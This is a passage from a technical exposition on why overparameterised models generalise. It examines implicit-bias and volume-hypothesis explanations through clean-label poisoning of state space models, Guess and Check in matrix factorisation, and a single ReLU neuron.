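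The smooth theory also does not cover overparameterised models, because their exact fits form a continuous set, which makes the minimum degenerate. For example, if the only training example has input $(1, 2)$ and label 1, gradient descent from zero finds the weights $(0.2, 0.4)$. If we add a poisoned example with input $(1, 0)$ and label 5, and give it a share $\varepsilon$ of the loss, the only exact fit becomes $(5, -2)$, and gradient descent converges to it for every positive $\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ delays the damage but does not reduce its final size, because the weights converge to the same fit and the time needed to fit the poisoned example grows like $1/\varepsilon$.

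## What the failures imply for explanations of generalisation

Slutzky and colleagues argue that their result on state space models rules out two common explanations of why overparameterised models generalise. Whether they are right depends on exactly what each explanation claims.

Explanations based on complexity minimisation assume that there is a function $R$ of the weights, independent of the training data, such that the algorithm always ends at a minimiser of $R$ among the interpolating solutions. For least squares from a zero start, $R$ is the Euclidean norm. Under this assumption, the model generalises if the true weights have a small $R$.

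The volume hypothesis, which Chiang and co-workers proposed in 2023, attributes generalisation to the solutions rather than the algorithm. According to the hypothesis, if weights are drawn from a prior, such as a standard random initialisation, and kept only if they fit the training data, far more of them will generalise well than not. This procedure, known as Guess and Check, should therefore work about as well as gradient descent, and so should almost any other optimiser that does not seek out bad fits.

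### The argument from clean labels

The argument against complexity minimisation has four steps:

1. On the original data, training reaches a solution $w$ that minimises $R$ among all fits.
2. Since $w$ generalises, it also fits the added example, whose label is correct.
3. Every fit to the enlarged training set also fits the original one, so none has a smaller $R$ than $w$.
4. Training on the enlarged set should therefore end at $w$ again.

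But adding one training sequence makes the SSM learn a different solution, which fails on longer sequences. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that no such $R$ explains generalisation in SSMs.

They also argue against the volume hypothesis. If most fits to the original data generalise, adding a correct example should remove bad fits and keep the good ones, so the share that generalise can only grow. Yet the trained model gets worse when correct examples are added.

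### When the original solution fits only approximately

Steps 3 and 4 are sound if $w$ fits the added example exactly and $R$ has no ties. Step 2 is the weak point, because a solution that generalises well may have a small error on the new example, and any error excludes it from the exact fits.

Least squares shows how much this can matter. The earlier regression example had true weights $(1, 1, -1)$ and the single training input $(1, 0, 0)$. Adding the input $(1, 0, 0.01)$ with its correct label, 0.99, changes the minimum-norm fit from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(1, 0, -1)$, even though the old fit's error on the new input was only 0.01. On the test input $(0, 1, 1)$, the error again rises from 0 to 1, although training minimised the same norm both times.

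The SSM theorem has the same gap, since it guarantees only that the original solution's error is at most $\varepsilon$, for any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$. In the theorem's smallest case, the student has eight trainable numbers $a_1, \dots, a_8$, and the correct response to an input of 1 is still 1 after any number of further steps. The original sequence tests only the response after six steps, so fitting it requires $\sum_j a_j^6 = 1$. The added sequence tests only the response after one step, so fitting it requires $\sum_j a_j = 1$. If seven of the numbers are 0.001 and the eighth is close to 1, the solution can satisfy the first equation exactly and still miss the second by about 0.007.

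A continuity argument closes part of this gap. Setting one $a_j$ to 1 and the rest to 0 fits both sequences exactly. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the good solutions approach a point of this kind. If $R$ is continuous and the same for all starting weights, that point also has the minimum value of $R$. The bad solution must then have the same value, because it minimises $R$ over a set that contains the point. Such an $R$ cannot explain why training ever reached the good solution rather than the bad one.

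The argument does not cover an $R$ that depends on the starting weights. In least squares, for example, $R$ can be the distance from the starting weights, which does not depend on the data. The argument also does not cover rules that hold only as the initialisation shrinks to zero, such as the nuclear norm theorem for commuting measurements. The SSM theorem concerns particular initialisations of finite size, and Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that these may fill only a small volume.

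For classifiers, step 2 fails even when the prediction is right. Adding a correctly classified point leaves the max-margin separator unchanged only if the separator's output on that point is already at least 1. In the earlier linear example, the output was 0.1. The poisoned CIFAR10 classifiers are therefore not evidence against complexity minimisation.

### Whether a correct example must help the majority

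Adding a correctly labelled example can reduce the share of good fits if "good" allows a small error rate, but not if it means right on every input. Suppose 90 of 100 equally likely fits are good, and an attacker adds a rare input, correctly labelled, that 85 of the good fits get wrong and all 10 bad fits get right. This leaves 5 good fits and 10 bad ones. An example drawn at random from the test distribution tends to raise the share of good fits, because fits with higher error rates are more likely to get it wrong and be excluded.

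Even if most fits are still good, a particular run may end at a bad one. The theorem uses specially chosen starting weights, so the failure counts against the claim that almost any optimiser would find a good fit, but much less against the claim that good fits occupy most of the volume of parameter space.

The theorem's setting contradicts the volume hypothesis more directly. With eight trainable parameters, the exact fits to the original sequence form a seven-dimensional surface, and only small regions around eight of its points generalise closely to longer sequences. Under any smooth prior, most of these fits generalise poorly, even without added examples. Gradient descent still reaches a good fit from the chosen starting points, so its success cannot be due to good fits being typical.

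### Guess and Check in matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation allows a direct comparison. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study the recovery of a low-rank matrix $W^*$ from linear measurements. Their model is

$$W = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1)\cdots)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function and the width $k$ is large enough to allow any rank. Guess and Check stops when the training loss falls below a threshold $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. The test loss is the average squared error on measurements perpendicular to the training ones, whose values the data alone leave undetermined.

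For linear, tanh and other anti-symmetric activations, Alexander and colleagues proved that as the width $k$ grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than chance, meaning a single draw of the weights that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the probability of a low test loss exceeds chance by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt k$. This is because each entry of $W$ sums contributions from $k$ hidden units, so the entries approach independent Gaussian variables. Perpendicular measurements of such a matrix are independent, so fitting some of them gives no information about the others. Soltanolkotabi and co-workers had earlier proved that gradient descent from small random weights recovers $W^*$ in the linear depth-2 case, under restricted isometry. Together, the two results prove that gradient descent can be necessary for generalisation.

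Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because its largest singular value outgrows the others exponentially. The depth theorem assumes a linear model, Gaussian weights rescaled so that their product has norm 1, and a target of rank 1 and norm 1. If the measurements satisfy restricted isometry, a nearly rank-one matrix that fits them must be close to the target. The probability that Guess and Check ends with a test loss greater than a constant times $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is therefore of order $1/d$.

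The experiments used 5-by-5 target matrices of rank 1, with 15 measurements and eight runs per setting. At depth 2, Guess and Check got worse as the width grew, until it did no better than chance. Gradient descent did well at every width, though less well with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. At width 5, Guess and Check improved as the depth rose towards 10, and its performance approached that of gradient descent.

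The width theorem holds the threshold fixed as the width grows, so a stricter threshold might still help at any given width. The depth theorem covers only rank-one targets, which deep random products resemble, so it does not show that random deep solutions recover matrices of higher rank.

### Evidence for the volume hypothesis

Theory supports the hypothesis when a small network can fit the data. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) established this for weights that take finitely many values, and *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended it to continuous weights. Suppose a ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ produces the labels, and the learner draws a network uniformly from all those of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fit those labels to within a small tolerance.

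The large network can contain the small one in many ways. In each layer, $w$ neurons copy the small network and the others stay inactive, so the weights leading out of the inactive neurons can take any value. This constrains only about $wW$ of the $W^2$ weights per layer. If each constrained weight must lie in a fraction $1/q$ of its range, the good fits fill at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of the weight space. A network with error rate $t$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-t)^n \le e^{-tn}$. Bad fits are therefore a small minority once $t$ is well above

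$$\frac{wWD\log q}{n}.$$

Since $\log q$ grows at most linearly in $d$, up to logarithmic factors, the error is of order $wdWD/n$. For $W = 1{,}000$, $D = 10$, $w = 10$ and $d = 2$, this is about $200{,}000/n$, ignoring constants and logarithms, although the network has roughly 9 million weights.

The bound grows with $W$, so for a fixed dataset it becomes uninformative as the network widens. It therefore does not conflict with the width theorem for matrices. Madhow and Wang also allow corrupted labels, but their upper bound on the error is then at least on the order of $W$ times the fraction of labels corrupted. At width 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

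The main experimental support comes from *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how much of the weight space belongs to networks with a given training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the networks that fill the most volume generally performed better on test data than those SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrower networks.

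### Experiments that favour gradient descent

Chiang and co-workers had reported similar accuracy for Guess and Check and SGD, but Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity to the starting weights. They trained small image classifiers on 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and co-workers' initialisation, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for Guess and Check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as every training image is classified correctly, and SGD nearly stops while the margin is still small. Guess and Check is not affected in this way, because the scale of the weights does not change the predictions of random ReLU networks. Greater width helped SGD but not Guess and Check.

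Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They examined networks whose weights are each +1 or −1 and used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many perfect fits have each test accuracy. For the simplest of their three networks, the table compares the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with that of full-batch gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

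| Dataset | Training images | Random fits | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks with more data. The gap does shrink in percentage points, but on MNIST the ratio of errors grows. Random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, and the ratio also rose for the other two networks. The data therefore support convergence between the two methods better on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, and 600 images are too few to settle what happens with training sets of ordinary size.

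Pakman and colleagues also doubt that the volume of good solutions can be a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test distribution, so anyone who says that good solutions occupy a large volume is already assuming that the true function suits the network. They prefer to start from the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, which implies that good solutions occupy a large volume when the true function is simple.

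### A single ReLU neuron

The clean-label argument can be made exact for a much simpler model than an SSM. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) studied a single neuron, $\max(0, w \cdot x)$, trained by gradient flow from $w = 0$ and counted as active at the start. Training on the inputs $(3, -1, 0)$ and $(4, 2, 0)$, with labels 16 and 18, ends at $w = (5, -1, 0)$.

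Now add the input $(0, 5, 5)$ with label 0. The old solution fits it exactly, because $w \cdot x = -5$ and the ReLU outputs 0. Yet training now ends at about $(5, -1, -0.21)$. Early in training $w_2$ is positive, so the neuron is active on the new input and the error pushes $w_3$ down. Later $w_2$ becomes negative and the neuron becomes inactive on that input, but $w_3$ keeps its value.

If training always minimised some $R$, both endpoints would need the same value of $R$. Rotating the inputs and rescaling the labels shows that $R$ would also have to be equal at $w$ and $w + v$ for every non-zero $w$ and every $v$ perpendicular to $w$ and about 4% as long. Chains of these equalities connect all directions. Because $R$ is also minimal at the endpoints, the result extends to all lengths, so $R$ must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero. No informative function of the weights can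 therefore describe this neuron's implicit bias exactly.

Norm minimisation still approximately describes the solution. Vardi and Shamir show that gradient flow never moves farther from any exact fit $w^*$, so $\|w(\infty) - w^*\| \le \|w^*\|$. The final norm is therefore at most twice the minimum, and in the example it exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1%. The bound also limits clean-label poisoning, since correctly labelled examples can never leave this neuron farther from the true weights than it started.

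Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for approximate functions, or for functions that depend on the data in a simple way. Without the simplicity requirement, the second suggestion would be trivial to satisfy, because $R$ could be 0 wherever training ends and 1 everywhere else.

### Describing the dynamics instead

Slutzky and colleagues describe how each part of an SSM grows, without asking what the endpoint minimises. In the case with eight numbers, training on both sequences gives

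$$\dot a_j = 6r_1a_j^5 + r_2,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the labels minus the current outputs. With only the original sequence, the second term is absent and learning is greedy. With both, the second term is the same for every component, so from near zero they rise together to about $\tfrac18$. If two of them start almost equal and slightly ahead, both can then grow to about 0.89 while the others fall to about −0.13. This fits both sequences, but the response to an input twelve steps back is 0.5 instead of 1.

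The equation of motion for SSMs is useful because it leads to a condition on the data that one can check before training: greedy learning requires the inputs near the end of each sequence to be small. Without such a condition, the equation would not be an explanation, since every training algorithm has equations of motion. In matrix completion, the connectivity of the observed entries is a similar condition. The equation also extends to SSMs inside nonlinear networks, but Slutzky and colleagues prove generalisation only in a much simpler setting. To explain why models trained on natural data generalise, this kind of account also needs evidence that such data usually meet its condition.
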